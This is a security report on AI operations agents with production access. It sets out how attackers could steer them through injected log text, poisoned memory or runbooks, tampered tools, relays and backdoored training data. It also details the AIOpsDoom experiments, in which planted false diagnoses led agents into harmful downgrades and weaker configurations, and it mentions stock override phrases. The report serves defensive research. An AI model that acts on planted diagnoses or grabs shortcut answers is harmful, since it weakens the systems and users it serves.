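# AI agents with production access as a route to infrastructure compromise

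## How operations agents work and where an attacker can reach them

An operations agent is a program that uses a large language model to investigate faults in running computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. Vendors also call these programs AIOps agents (from "AI for IT operations") or SRE agents (from "site reliability engineering", the discipline of keeping large services running). Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent.

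An operations agent needs production access, which means permission to read or change the systems that serve real users. This access can be broad. Microsoft says its agent can manage resources including virtual machines, load balancers, network security groups and databases. An attacker who can influence the agent's diagnosis may get it to do damage using permissions the attacker never had.

### One incident in an online shop

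A hypothetical bicycle-parts shop runs on several programs, including a website, a checkout service and an order database. At 14:05 the shop's engineers deploy release 42 of the checkout service. By 14:15 one payment in eight is failing, and a monitoring rule for the error rate triggers an alert.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security analysis of operations agents by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides the agent's working cycle into activation, analysis and the submission of a solution. An alert, a support ticket or an engineer's typed request can activate the agent. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the company's agent first compares a new alert with investigations from a recent window, typically 20 minutes, and either links the alert to one of them or opens a new investigation. Anyone who can cause enough errors on the website can set off an alert, so outsiders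 have some influence over when the agent runs.

During the analysis, the agent queries telemetry, the records that a system keeps about itself. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, and in the shop they show that errors began at 14:08 while processor load stayed normal. Traces follow a single request from program to program, and the trace of one failed payment shows that it waited thirty seconds for the database. Logs are text records of single events, and the checkout service's log repeats the line "no free database connection". The agent then checks the deployment history and finds that release 42 went out three minutes before the first error. It reads the changed code, which opens a new database connection for every item in the basket. Each result goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose the next query.

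The agent now names a root cause (release 42 uses up the database connections) and a remediation, the action that should end the fault. Here, this is a rollback to the earlier release, 41.

Real products work in much the same way. AWS describes an investigation that began with an alarm about server errors. The agent tested several hypotheses, traced the fault to a recent code change that had pushed a database past its write limit, and suggested either adding database capacity or rolling back the change, all in under five minutes. This is a vendor's demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

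A rollback is usually the most cautious repair, but Google Cloud notes that returning to an older program may be unsafe while the service is receiving a new configuration. A rollback can also bring back faults that later releases fixed. Suppose release 40 of the checkout service fixed a flaw that let strangers read card numbers. Rolling back to release 41 would keep the fix, but rolling back to release 39 would restore the flaw.

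### Agents that advise and agents that act alone

Whether an agent advises or works unsupervised makes no difference until it is time to make a repair. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes both options for Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes a rollback and an administrator presses Approve or Deny, while in Autonomous mode it performs the rollback and reports it afterwards.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle any familiar pattern alone. The agent as a whole starts in Review, but that setting is only a fallback. Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan (the customer's instructions for handling a class of alerts), so a customer who accepts the defaults could end up with an unsupervised agent on live systems.

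Review mode also lets the agent send emails, post in chats and query outside data sources without approval, which is required only for commands that change Azure infrastructure. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* includes among those commands the one that creates role assignments, which Azure customers use to grant permissions.

AWS's documentation is less consistent because the product has been changing. Its security guidance says the agent's tools cannot alter resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. But AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions created in June and revised in August, allows nearly every action on every AWS service outside nine groups, which mostly concern accounts, identities and access. The policy is meant for changes that an operator has approved, but nothing in its text makes the permissions depend on approval. The agent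 service handles approval separately. AWS's *ApprovalAction* explains that the agent's run pauses until the operator's decision arrives. If that pause failed, the policy's permissions would block few of the agent's actions.

An approval step also depends on the engineer's ability to spot a wrong diagnosis. An engineer who reads the raw logs might notice something odd, but one who is woken at night and shown a summary with an Approve button has to rely mostly on the agent's account.

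### Three ways to harm the shop

Suppose an attacker wants the card numbers and knows about the security hole in release 39. The attacker could break in through another flaw in the shop's servers. They could also take over the agent, either by stealing its login credentials or by exploiting a fault in the agent service that lets outsiders issue commands through it. Or, without breaking into the servers or taking over the agent, they could get the agent to roll back to release 39 by making that look like the right repair.

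Inducement requires the least access and produces the least suspicious command. The rollback comes from the correct account, with valid credentials and the necessary permission, while a real alert is open. Identity and access management checks who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it, so it allows the rollback. Once release 39 is running, the attacker can exploit the old vulnerability, so inducement may be only the first step in an ordinary break-in.

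Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in the system directory where it was stored, so Tymshare's programmers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

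The user never had permission to touch that file. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

The shop's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the shop's permission to roll back releases, and it reads text that originates with customers. If an attacker's text leads it to reinstall release 39, the attacker has used the shop's authority for their own purpose. The shop's case is worse than Tymshare's because Tymshare's user ran the compiler openly and had some authority of their own to lend it, while the attacker at the shop never addresses the agent.

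Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a reference supplied by the user, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no reference to it. It is hard to see how to apply this to operations agents. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, repeats a similar rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An operations agent that followed this rule while reading customers' failed requests would have only a customer's privileges, so it could not repair anything.

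### Where inducement can enter

The attack works because a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions. It receives the developer's instructions, the alert and the log lines as one sequence of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A database can keep a user's input permanently separate from its commands, but David C explains that a model has no equivalent mechanism, and that training it to give priority to the developer's instructions only makes it less likely to confuse data with instructions. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", because designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

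Attackers can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent will read so that the agent acts on it. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In the shop, the attacker might search for a nonexistent product whose "name" reads like an engineer's note saying that a fault introduced in release 40 is causing the checkout errors and that the shop should return to release 39. The website logs the text of the failed search, and the agent finds it while looking for the cause of the errors. Pasquini and colleagues tested this kind of attack with false error messages. The text doesn't need to give the agent an order, because an agent looking for a diagnosis can act on a plausible false one.

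An operations agent reads text from sources such as logs, tickets and resource tags (labels that customers attach to their cloud machines). AWS warns that any of these could carry injected text, and makes customers responsible for connecting only trusted sources. That is difficult for a public online shop, whose error logs are useful because they record what strangers typed.

An attacker can also reach an agent through its memory and runbooks. A runbook is a written procedure for handling a known fault, and AWS lets customers encode theirs as "skills" that the agent follows. Microsoft advertises that its agent remembers every investigation, including root causes and the steps that resolved them. If the shop's agent once accepts that payment errors call for release 39 and stores that conclusion, it may apply the same repair to the next payment fault, even if the attacker is gone. Some runbooks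 also change without a person rewriting them. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes agents that monitor and improve the company's incident playbooks based on how engineers use them.

The agent also depends on plug-ins, code packages, configuration and the standing instructions its developer wrote. An attacker who alters any of these can change what the agent reads or what a tool does when the agent calls it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. AWS cautions that tools customers add through MCP may lack the security controls of AWS's own tools and can open further routes for injection.

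An attacker can also target the connection to the model. The agent program and the model usually run in different places, so at every step the program sends text to the model, and the reply determines the next command. Someone who controls a relay between the two could replace "roll back to 41" with "roll back to 39". The shop would then get the bad release even though the model had reasoned correctly from unaltered logs.

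Training data is the remaining entry point and the one furthest from the organisation that runs the agent. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The planted behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in an error message.

### A poisoned model and a poisoned pipeline

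Data poisoning changes the model itself. The other attacks target the reasoning pipeline, which includes everything that provides input to the agent's decisions or transmits them while it runs, and leave the model unchanged. The two kinds of attack require different access and different repairs.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | How long the effect can last | Where a defender could look |
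|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to get examples into the data that trains or adapts the model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The training data; tests that happen to include the trigger |
| Logs, tickets, tags | Sometimes only the public website | While the text falls within the period the agent searches | The stored text and the agent's record of what it read |
| Memory and runbooks | Write access, or an earlier input that the agent saved | Until someone corrects the entry | The entry's history and origin |
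| Tools and instruction files | A foothold at a supplier or in a code repository | Until someone removes the altered version | Comparison with a known good copy |
| Connection to the model | Control of a relay or of the setting that selects it | As long as that control lasts | Differences between what the model sent and what the agent received |

An attacker who poisons training data has to work far in advance, often without knowing which model the shop will buy or which tools the agent will have. But one success could affect every customer of the model, and cleaning the shop's logs would not remove the poisoning. Writing to the shop's logs instead lets an attacker fit the text to the current fault and release numbers, but the work has to be repeated for each new target.

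Whether a planted log line is a pipeline problem or a training-data problem depends partly on what happens to old telemetry. AWS states that it does not train models on its agent's data, on chat messages or on data from connected sources, so in that product a planted log line should remain a pipeline problem. A company that trained a model on its own incident history would also be training it on anything outsiders had written into the old logs.

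After a bad rollback, the shop's engineers would want to know which kind of attack they had suffered. They could start with a journal like the one AWS's agent keeps, which records its reasoning steps and actions and which the agent cannot later edit. If the false note about release 39 appears there among the log lines, the engineers can delete it and run the investigation again. A sound repair the second time shows that the note affected the result, but the model could still have a backdoor, because the note might have contained the trigger. Running the original logs through an unrelated model would give weak further evidence, since two models without backdoors can also differ in how easily false text misleads them.

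## Google's operations agents and the value of their authority to an attacker

An attacker's gain from deceiving an operations agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do and who checks its actions first. Google runs such agents on its own production systems, and Google Cloud has published an account of their permissions and the limits its engineers have placed on them.

### What Google's agents may do

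Google's AI Operator responds first to production alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, decides on a root cause and chooses a fix. An engineer must accept the proposal for critical operations, but AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents. It then waits for a set period, and if the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for another fix. Google Cloud says AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but doesn't say how many ended in a change that no engineer had approved.

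The two arrangements are levels 2 and 3 on Google's scale of autonomy:

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the repair | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2, partial | Automation | Engineer | Automation |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation, for well-defined scenarios | Automation |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation, including a series of different repairs for an unfamiliar fault |

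Google moves agents up this scale through what it calls progressive authorization. An agent that makes changes starts at level 2. It advances only for specific kinds of incident, after a sustained record of choosing the repairs that human experts had marked as correct. An answer of "roll back" earns no credit unless the agent also names the right program and version.

Even at level 3, AI Operator can't change production directly. It sends each request to a separate service, Actus, which performs a trial run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way. Google also assesses the risk of each action at that moment, considering deployments in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure Google tolerates over a period. If the risk is too high, Actus lowers the request to level 2 and asks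 an engineer.

Google Cloud's example is draining a cell, which means removing a group of servers from the load balancer, the system that distributes incoming requests. Draining a cell might be low-risk under normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak.

Suppose the bicycle-parts shop had four cells, each able to serve 100 requests a second. At three in the morning, customers send 120 requests a second, which any three cells can easily handle. On the evening of a sale they send 340, so draining one cell leaves 40 requests a second unserved. The command and the permission are the same both times. An attacker who can influence when the agent acts would choose the evening of the sale.

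### What Azure SRE Agent and AWS Ops Agent may do

Azure SRE Agent can make a change only if its run mode lets it proceed and it has permission to reach the resource. Microsoft offers customers two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. A Reader agent can only observe. To restart a service, it must ask an administrator to let it use their authority for that operation, even when an incident has triggered it to act autonomously.

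A Privileged agent has its own permissions over the resource groups that the customer assigns to it. In documentation from May 2026, Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. If a customer combines Privileged permissions with Autonomous mode, little else therefore limits the agent besides those permissions. Microsoft also lets customers connect the agent to their AWS and Google Cloud environments. Google Cloud connections start with read access, and switching one to write access does not expand the permissions the customer has granted within Google Cloud.

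*How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent autonomously handled more than 35,000 incidents inside the company in nine months. This is Microsoft's own figure, and it may include investigations that ended without any change to a live system.

AWS's agent did little more than advise until August 2026, when AWS announced "directed actions" in *What's new*. The agent performs these when an operator explicitly asks it to. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default. AWS's guidance describing a largely read-only agent predates this release.

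Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature three days after its release. The test and the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes show that the very broad AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy sets only the maximum permissions the agent can receive. When an operator approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. The policy allowed Takayama's agent to add a rule to a security group (a firewall around a cloud machine), but the agent couldn't do so because that operation wasn't on the list. The agent also refuses to delete resources, even with an operator's approval.

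In November 2026, AWS expanded the agent's actions on outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty and added a way to connect a company's whole group of AWS accounts to one agent, according to its *Document history*. In December, AWS documented mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and that an operator can stop or reverse. AWS says customers still approve actions before they run.

### Draining healthy servers

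An attacker who wants to take the shop offline could flood it with requests. On an ordinary afternoon, customers send 250 requests a second to four cells that can together serve 400, so the attacker has to add more than 150. If the agent has drained one healthy cell, the attacker only has to add more than 50. Customers whose requests fail tend to try again, which adds to the load. Errors then appear in the remaining cells, and an agent that mistakes them for a new fault might drain another cell.

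This works only if the agent controls traffic and receives false evidence that a healthy cell is faulty. The shop must also have little spare capacity at that hour, and no check must block the drain for that reason. Google's design addresses this last condition by having its control service verify available capacity and limit the rate of such actions across the company. An attacker could still add traffic after the capacity check, but the rate limit would make it hard to drain a second cell.

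The attack is an inference. Google Cloud discusses the peak-hour drain as an operational risk and reports no case of an outsider inducing one.

### Rerouting traffic through a weaker path

Suppose the shop's traffic normally passes through a filter that rejects malicious requests, and an emergency route to the same servers bypasses it. The attacker causes errors that make the filter look responsible for failed payments. If the agent switches to the emergency route, payments work again, but the attacker can now send requests the filter would have rejected.

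Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an AWS agent that already investigates similar problems. It reads firewall logs, rules and route tables to find out why a firewall is blocking traffic, then recommends a fix for review. One of AWS's examples involves a domain blocklist. A domain might be listed by mistake, or because thieves use it to receive stolen data. The firewall log would show blocked connections either way, so the agent has to find out why the rule exists. An attacker could try to supply a false reason for removing the rule.

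Rerouting is harmful only if a weaker path exists, the agent can select it and the attacker can use it. Takayama's test confirms that a commercial agent can change a route. AWS's agent added a network route in a test environment after Takayama approved the operation, and the application recovered. The fault was staged and the repair was correct, so it is still an inference that an attacker could induce a harmful route.

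Checking the result afterwards may not help. AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, and AWS's agent confirms that the issue is resolved. Bypassing the shop's filter would pass both checks because it ends the payment errors.

### Rolling back a security fix

Google Cloud treats the loss of security fixes in rollbacks as a growing problem even without an attacker. As AI tools speed up programming, engineers may submit dozens of changes in quick succession, so a single rollback is more likely to remove security patches too. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the pull requests in which programmers propose changes. Instead of rolling back, it prefers to switch off the faulty feature or quickly write a new fix.

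*Fix It Before They Feel It* (saziz_msft, 2025), a Microsoft demonstration, suggests how an attacker could exploit the problem. Azure SRE Agent checks each new deployment against a stored record of normal response times. If responses are more than 20% slower, the agent restores the previous version without asking anyone. A deliberately bad release raised response times from about 50 milliseconds to about 1,500, and the agent began the rollback roughly four seconds after the alert.

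Outsiders can influence response times without planting any text for the agent to read. If the shop used this arrangement, an attacker could wait for a release that closed a security hole and then send a burst of slow, complicated searches. If responses normally took 50 milliseconds, an average just above 60 would cross the threshold, and the agent would undo the release and reopen the hole.

The attacker's searches would have to count towards the average, and the release that the agent removes would have to be the one containing the fix. The attacker would also have to exploit the hole before an engineer redeployed the fix. The demonstration shows that the agent can roll back a live service without approval, but it is an inference that an attacker could trigger the rollback with slow searches. The next section examines a demonstration by Pasquini and colleagues, who induced a software downgrade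 with false error messages instead.

A rollback can also restore an old configuration. If the shop once left an administration page open to the internet, returning to settings from that period would expose it again, unless engineers have since removed the page from the software. This harm is also inferred.

### What makes an agent's authority valuable

An agent often has access to more systems than any one program it repairs. Breaking into the shop's search service gives an attacker that service's access, but deceiving the agent may let them affect the checkout, the database and the network without breaking into any of them. The risk is greatest when the agent has standing permissions, which it holds all the time. Google therefore gives each agent its own identity and grants access only on demand. This limits what an attacker could do with stolen credentials, but it does less to prevent harm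 from a deceived agent, which will request access for a harmful repair just as it would for a good one.

An agent's speed also makes its authority more valuable to an attacker. According to AbdulAziz, Microsoft's Azure App Service team cut its time to mitigate incidents from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to three minutes with the agent. This helps customers when the agent's diagnosis is right, but engineers may have only minutes to notice a wrong one before the agent changes a live system.

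The record may look normal afterwards. AWS attributes every directed action to the operator who approved it, so a harmful repair would be recorded as an engineer's decision. Google's requirement for an open incident might not help, since the attacker's own requests may have caused the incident. The daily report in saziz_msft's demonstration lists nine deployments and three rollbacks, so one more rollback would hardly stand out.

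Outsiders can influence these systems through public inputs. Google's Detectr, for example, looks for outages in social media posts, support requests and product forums. It discards irrelevant posts, groups similar complaints and sends a report to the team responsible. Google Cloud argues that the effort of writing a complaint filters out noise, and that the number of complaints indicates how serious a problem is. But someone willing to write complaints from many fake accounts could get past that filter and make a false outage look serious. Google Cloud doesn't say that Detectr's reports can trigger AI Operator, so a false outage might only waste an engineer's time. If a company connected such a system directly to its repair agent, though, strangers could influence when the agent acts.

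### Why the prize may be small

The simplest defence is to give the agent no authority that an attacker would want to use. In *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, Meesala (2026) draws on building an agent and testing it against simulated failures to recommend read-only access by default. Most early incident work is finding out what changed and when, which doesn't require write access. Meesala would also replace general command-line access with narrow tools, such as one that only retrieves a service's recent deployments. A malicious log line might still mislead such an agent but couldn't make it delete a database.

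This argument is strong for any agent whose advice goes only to an engineer who checks the evidence. It is weaker when another program acts on the advice. AWS has published a design in which its agent's mitigation plan goes automatically to Kiro CLI, a coding agent. Kiro CLI changes the shared code and opens a pull request, and approving it triggers deployment. The first agent needs no permission to change production, but a change based on a false diagnosis could reach customers if the single human reviewer approved it.

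Read access alone can also be valuable to an attacker. AWS warns that its agent doesn't remove personal information from the summaries it writes, and advises customers to remove such information from their logs. An attacker might induce an agent to copy this data into a support ticket they could read, though this too is an inference.

Progressive authorization also makes an agent's authority less valuable to an attacker, because an agent that acts alone only on minor, familiar incidents can do only limited damage to the service's availability. But a repair that poses little risk to availability can still matter a great deal for security. Rolling back one small service may inconvenience nobody and still reopen the vulnerability that exposes card numbers. Google Cloud's example risk factors are all operational, and none covers known vulnerabilities in the version that a rollback would restore.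 The agent's record of success has a similar weakness. Google tests its agents on recent real incidents, in which most of the evidence is presumably genuine, so a good score is a poor guide to how an agent would respond to false evidence.

Reversing an agent's actions helps mainly with outages. Google's engineers can pause every agent action with the "Red Button", and a drained cell can return to service within minutes. Redeploying release 42 would close the shop's security hole, but it wouldn't recover card numbers the attacker had already copied.

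The attacker also has to learn or guess that the shop uses an agent, which evidence the agent reads and which old versions are vulnerable. If the shop has an unpatched server, breaking into that would probably be easier.

### Which agents are worth attacking

The most attractive target is an agent that can make security-relevant changes on its own authority, relies on evidence that outsiders can influence, and has no independent security check on its changes before they take effect. An Azure SRE Agent with Privileged permissions and an automatic rollback triggered by response time comes close, unless the customer has added a separate check on the version being restored.

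Google's level 3 agents are harder targets, especially for drains, because Actus checks capacity independently of the agent's diagnosis. The protection is less certain for rollbacks, because a version can pass every operational check and still be vulnerable. With AWS's directed actions, the attacker also has to get the operator to accept a bad repair. A read-only agent that reports to a careful engineer is a poor target unless the attacker wants the data it can read.

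## AIOpsDoom: false error messages that steer an agent's repairs

Using slow searches to trigger a rollback is only an inference, but Pasquini and colleagues have tested a similar attack. They built a program called AIOpsDoom that plants false diagnoses in a website's telemetry through the site's public pages. In a paper for USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference, they report that the agents they tested chose the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials.

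### What the attacker needs

The attacker in these experiments can do only what any website visitor can do, such as open pages, search and fail to log in. They can't edit the logs, and they don't know which agent or model the company uses, which parts of a visitor's request end up in telemetry, or whether an engineer must approve repairs.

The target must use an operations agent and have a public interface, and at least one telemetry record must include data received through that interface. Most public websites probably meet this last condition, because engineers need details of failed requests to diagnose the failures.

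Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues on misleading automated network defences with false telemetry. Both groups assumed a much stronger attacker, who had already broken into part of the system.

AIOpsDoom also differs from traditional log injection, in which attackers use line breaks or control characters to forge log entries or cut them short. AIOpsDoom produces genuine entries, since the website did receive a failed request and recorded it correctly. Strict format checks on log entries therefore don't stop the attack.

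The main experiment assumes that the company hasn't prepared for this attack, so the 90% figure applies to agents without special protection. That assumption is reasonable for the first study of the problem.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, scanning the target to learn what software it runs and often which version. AIOpsDoom's crawler then records the requests a browser sends while someone uses the site, and keeps those that accept input, such as searches and login attempts. The attacker also decides which harmful repair they want the agent to make.

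Next, the attacker causes errors that put their message into the telemetry. AIOpsDoom does this with a fuzzer, a program that sends many malformed requests. It places the message in one field after another, including fields that visitors never see, such as the one that identifies the browser. It also requests nonexistent pages with the message in their addresses. In the bicycle-parts shop, the attacker could enter the message as the username in a failed login or as the product name in a failed search.

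An agent often reads only the most recent telemetry, so the fuzzer sends its requests in random order. This makes it more likely that the agent will see at least one entry from each part of the site.

The attack then depends on the agent starting an investigation. If the agent responds to alerts, the fuzzer's errors may trigger one. In the main experiment, the alert required more than 100 failed requests within 60 seconds. If the agent responds to support tickets, the attacker can submit a complaint, provided the company accepts tickets from outsiders. If it runs on a schedule, the attacker can fill the telemetry with errors and wait.

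In the final stage, exploitation, the attacker takes advantage of the weakness the agent has introduced.

### A false cause and a matching repair

The attacker's message has two parts, which Pasquini and colleagues call the lead and the body. The lead gives a plausible but false cause for the errors the agent is investigating. The body recommends a repair that would make sense if that cause were real but that weakens the system.

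Since the attacker produces the errors, they can choose ones that fit the lead. For example, they could pair a message about a broken login system with a burst of failed logins. They can also make the message more specific by mentioning software found during reconnaissance. In an extended version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues automate the writing with GPT-4.1, giving it the results of a scan, the expected alert and the desired repair. AIOpsDoom then adds a short label that presents the message as a suggested answer. The researchers found these labels particularly useful against more capable models.

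Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an agent finds an easy way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, usually because of a flaw in its environment or scoring rule. In the adversarial version, an attacker plants the easy answer in the environment. The agent still works on its assigned task of finding a cause and a repair, but the attacker has supplied both.

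The agent's notes from one run fit this description. The agent found nothing unusual in measurements of network errors and memory use, so it planned to examine the web server's logs and mentioned three other services that might be worth checking. In the logs, it read the planted diagnosis, noted that it matched the alert, and decided to submit its answer next.

The agent may have been looking for a shortcut, but it might also have treated any explanation in a log as a colleague's finding. Neither the notes nor the experiments show which. This matters for defence because training a model to investigate more thoroughly might not help if it still can't tell who wrote the evidence.

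### The results of 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues ran their experiments in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud systems for testing operations agents. They attacked three applications: a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) and a hotel booking service (HotelReservation).

The tests used two agent frameworks, the software that organises how a model uses its tools. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can apply lessons from past failures. Each framework ran with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1, and the agents could read telemetry and run commands for up to 35 steps.

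The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs. It could add a malicious source of software packages, which would let the attacker supply code for the system to install. It could also downgrade a program to a version with known vulnerabilities, or weaken a security setting, for instance by switching internal health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections.

This gives 36 combinations of application, framework, model and repair. Pasquini and colleagues tried each one five times and rebuilt the application on fresh virtual machines before every trial.

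| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All trials | 90% |
| SocialNet | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 82% |
| ReAct | 91% |
| Flash | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Malicious package source | 88% |
| Weaker configuration | 88% |
| Software downgrade | 93% |

*Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini's summary for security managers, gives the overall average as 89.2%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

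The applications differed mainly in how much of a visitor's text reached their telemetry. In HotelReservation, an attacker could influence only traces, which recorded only the web addresses of requests. Web addresses can't contain spaces, so the software replaced spaces and some punctuation with codes, which made the message harder to read. The attack still worked in 82% of trials. The detailed table in the extended version matches that rate, but the paper's chart of failures, which shows 13 failed runs for HotelReservation, does not.

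AstronomyShop produced a large amount of telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, so the agent was less likely to come across the message. Every 100 fuzzer requests to AstronomyShop produced only about 5.5 telemetry entries containing the message, compared with about 75 for SocialNet. Yet the attack succeeded almost as often on AstronomyShop as on SocialNet. A few false entries can evidently mislead an agent, so reducing their number may provide little protection.

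GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to notice that the planted text didn't belong in a log, but the attack still worked in 82.2% of trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination of framework and model. Investigating for longer didn't always help the agent resist. When the attacker wanted a downgrade on SocialNet, Flash with GPT-4.1 took an average of 18.6 steps, about three times as many as Flash with GPT-4o, and chose the downgrade in all five trials.

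All three applications were healthy when the trials began, and the only problem was the stream of bad requests from AIOpsDoom. The correct response would have been to identify the source and block or slow it. In a real outage, the agent would also see evidence of a genuine fault, which might lead it to the right repair despite the false message. The experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

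Pasquini and colleagues tested other ways of starting the agent, using Flash with GPT-4.1. When an alert for failed logins on SocialNet started the agent, it made the harmful repair in all ten trials, five for each of the two repairs tested. When the agent ran on a schedule without any alert, the attack succeeded in four of five trials each on SocialNet and AstronomyShop, and in three of five on HotelReservation. These samples are small, but they suggest that the attack doesn't depend on one particular alert.

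### What counted as a successful attack

A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted. OpenAI's o4-mini, which none of the agents used, compared the two texts to decide whether they matched. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, though they acknowledge that it may have made some elsewhere.

The success rates therefore measure how often an agent chose a harmful repair, not how often the repair would have worked or how often an attacker could then have broken in. For example, a downgrade might fail because the old version is no longer available, or the company might have another safeguard against the old vulnerability.

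The trials showed agents choosing repairs that could lead to the compromise of their own clusters. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a paper from November 2026, goes beyond this evidence by describing the attack as having steered agents "into compromising their own clusters".

Some of the agents' answers also included a safer option. In one published example from SocialNet, the agent recommended either switching health checks to an unencrypted connection or configuring the server to support the required encryption. The second option would have been harmless, and an engineer or another program receiving the answer could have chosen it. The answer almost certainly still counted as a successful attack, because every SocialNet trial with the harmful repair did.

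The models are also old (the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1), so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict how current models would behave. LogJack, covered in the next section, provides evidence on newer models. Pasquini and colleagues also didn't attack a commercial product such as Microsoft's or AWS's agent, whose permissions and checks differ from those in AIOpsLab.

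The experiments show that an outsider can use a website's normal logging to get a false diagnosis into an agent's recommendation, without breaking into anything first. An attacker can also keep trying, and may need to succeed only once.

### Why downgrades worked best

Pasquini and colleagues think downgrades succeeded most often because they resemble a normal response to an incident. A recommendation to downgrade therefore looks less strange than one to add an unfamiliar source of software.

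The detailed results only partly support this explanation. The downgrade attack succeeded in every trial on SocialNet and AstronomyShop. On HotelReservation, it succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o, but in only three of five trials for each framework with GPT-4.1. A familiar repair may not have been appealing enough when the message was hard to read and the model was better at noticing oddities.

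On AstronomyShop, the message blamed a recent upgrade of a program that directs web traffic. The agent repeated this claim in its diagnosis, although Pasquini and colleagues had just installed the application in its default state and had not upgraded anything. An agent could have rejected the claim by checking it against a reliable deployment history. This check would help less in the bicycle-parts shop, where there really was a recent release for the attacker to blame.

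Agents also added true details to the false diagnoses. In one SocialNet trial, the planted message made a general claim about the web server. The agent found the server's exact name and version and included both in its explanation. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis.

Pasquini and colleagues describe these details as information that isn't publicly available. That seems doubtful for the version number, because the same number appears in the message they generated from scan results for their failed-login test. But even if the attacker already knew the version number, it could mislead an engineer, because the agent appeared to have done some independent checking. The agent had confirmed only that the server existed and which version it was, and neither fact showed that the server was causing the errors.

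In another example, an AstronomyShop agent supported its false diagnosis by citing real connection errors and failed requests in the logs. The fuzzer probably caused some of these errors, in which case the attacker supplied both the explanation and some of the symptoms that seemed to confirm it.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details make a bad repair more likely to pass human review. This is plausible, but no engineers took part in the experiments.

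### Why ordinary injection text and detectors failed

To test whether the two-part message mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten standard prompt-injection phrases from public sources. Some were commands to ignore previous instructions, while others presented the request as part of a novel or a role-playing game. The researchers paired each phrase with a harmful repair, and AIOpsDoom delivered the text in the usual way. They tested the phrases against ReAct with GPT-4o on SocialNet, which should have been the easiest target.

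None of these attacks worked. In 53.6% of the trials, the agent identified the text as malicious, and in 42.9% it ignored the text and proposed an unrelated repair. In the remaining 3.6%, it ran out of steps.

This comparison suggests that the message, not just the burst of errors, determined the agent's answer. Given ordinary injection text, the agent often reached roughly the right diagnosis. In one case, it blamed malicious or badly formed requests and recommended limiting the number of requests per address.

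The comparison is a weak test of prompt injection in general, though. The standard phrases came from attempts to manipulate chatbots, and a sentence about writing a novel looks out of place in a server log. A fairer comparison would use an instruction that resembled a note from the company's own engineers. But AIOpsDoom's messages also tell the agent what to do, so they might differ little from such a note. Their advantage may come more from giving instructions that suit the task than from avoiding instructions.

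Pasquini and colleagues also tested three prompt injection detectors, applying each one separately to every line the agent received from the system.

| Detector | Developer or type | Share of attack messages it missed |
|---|---|---|
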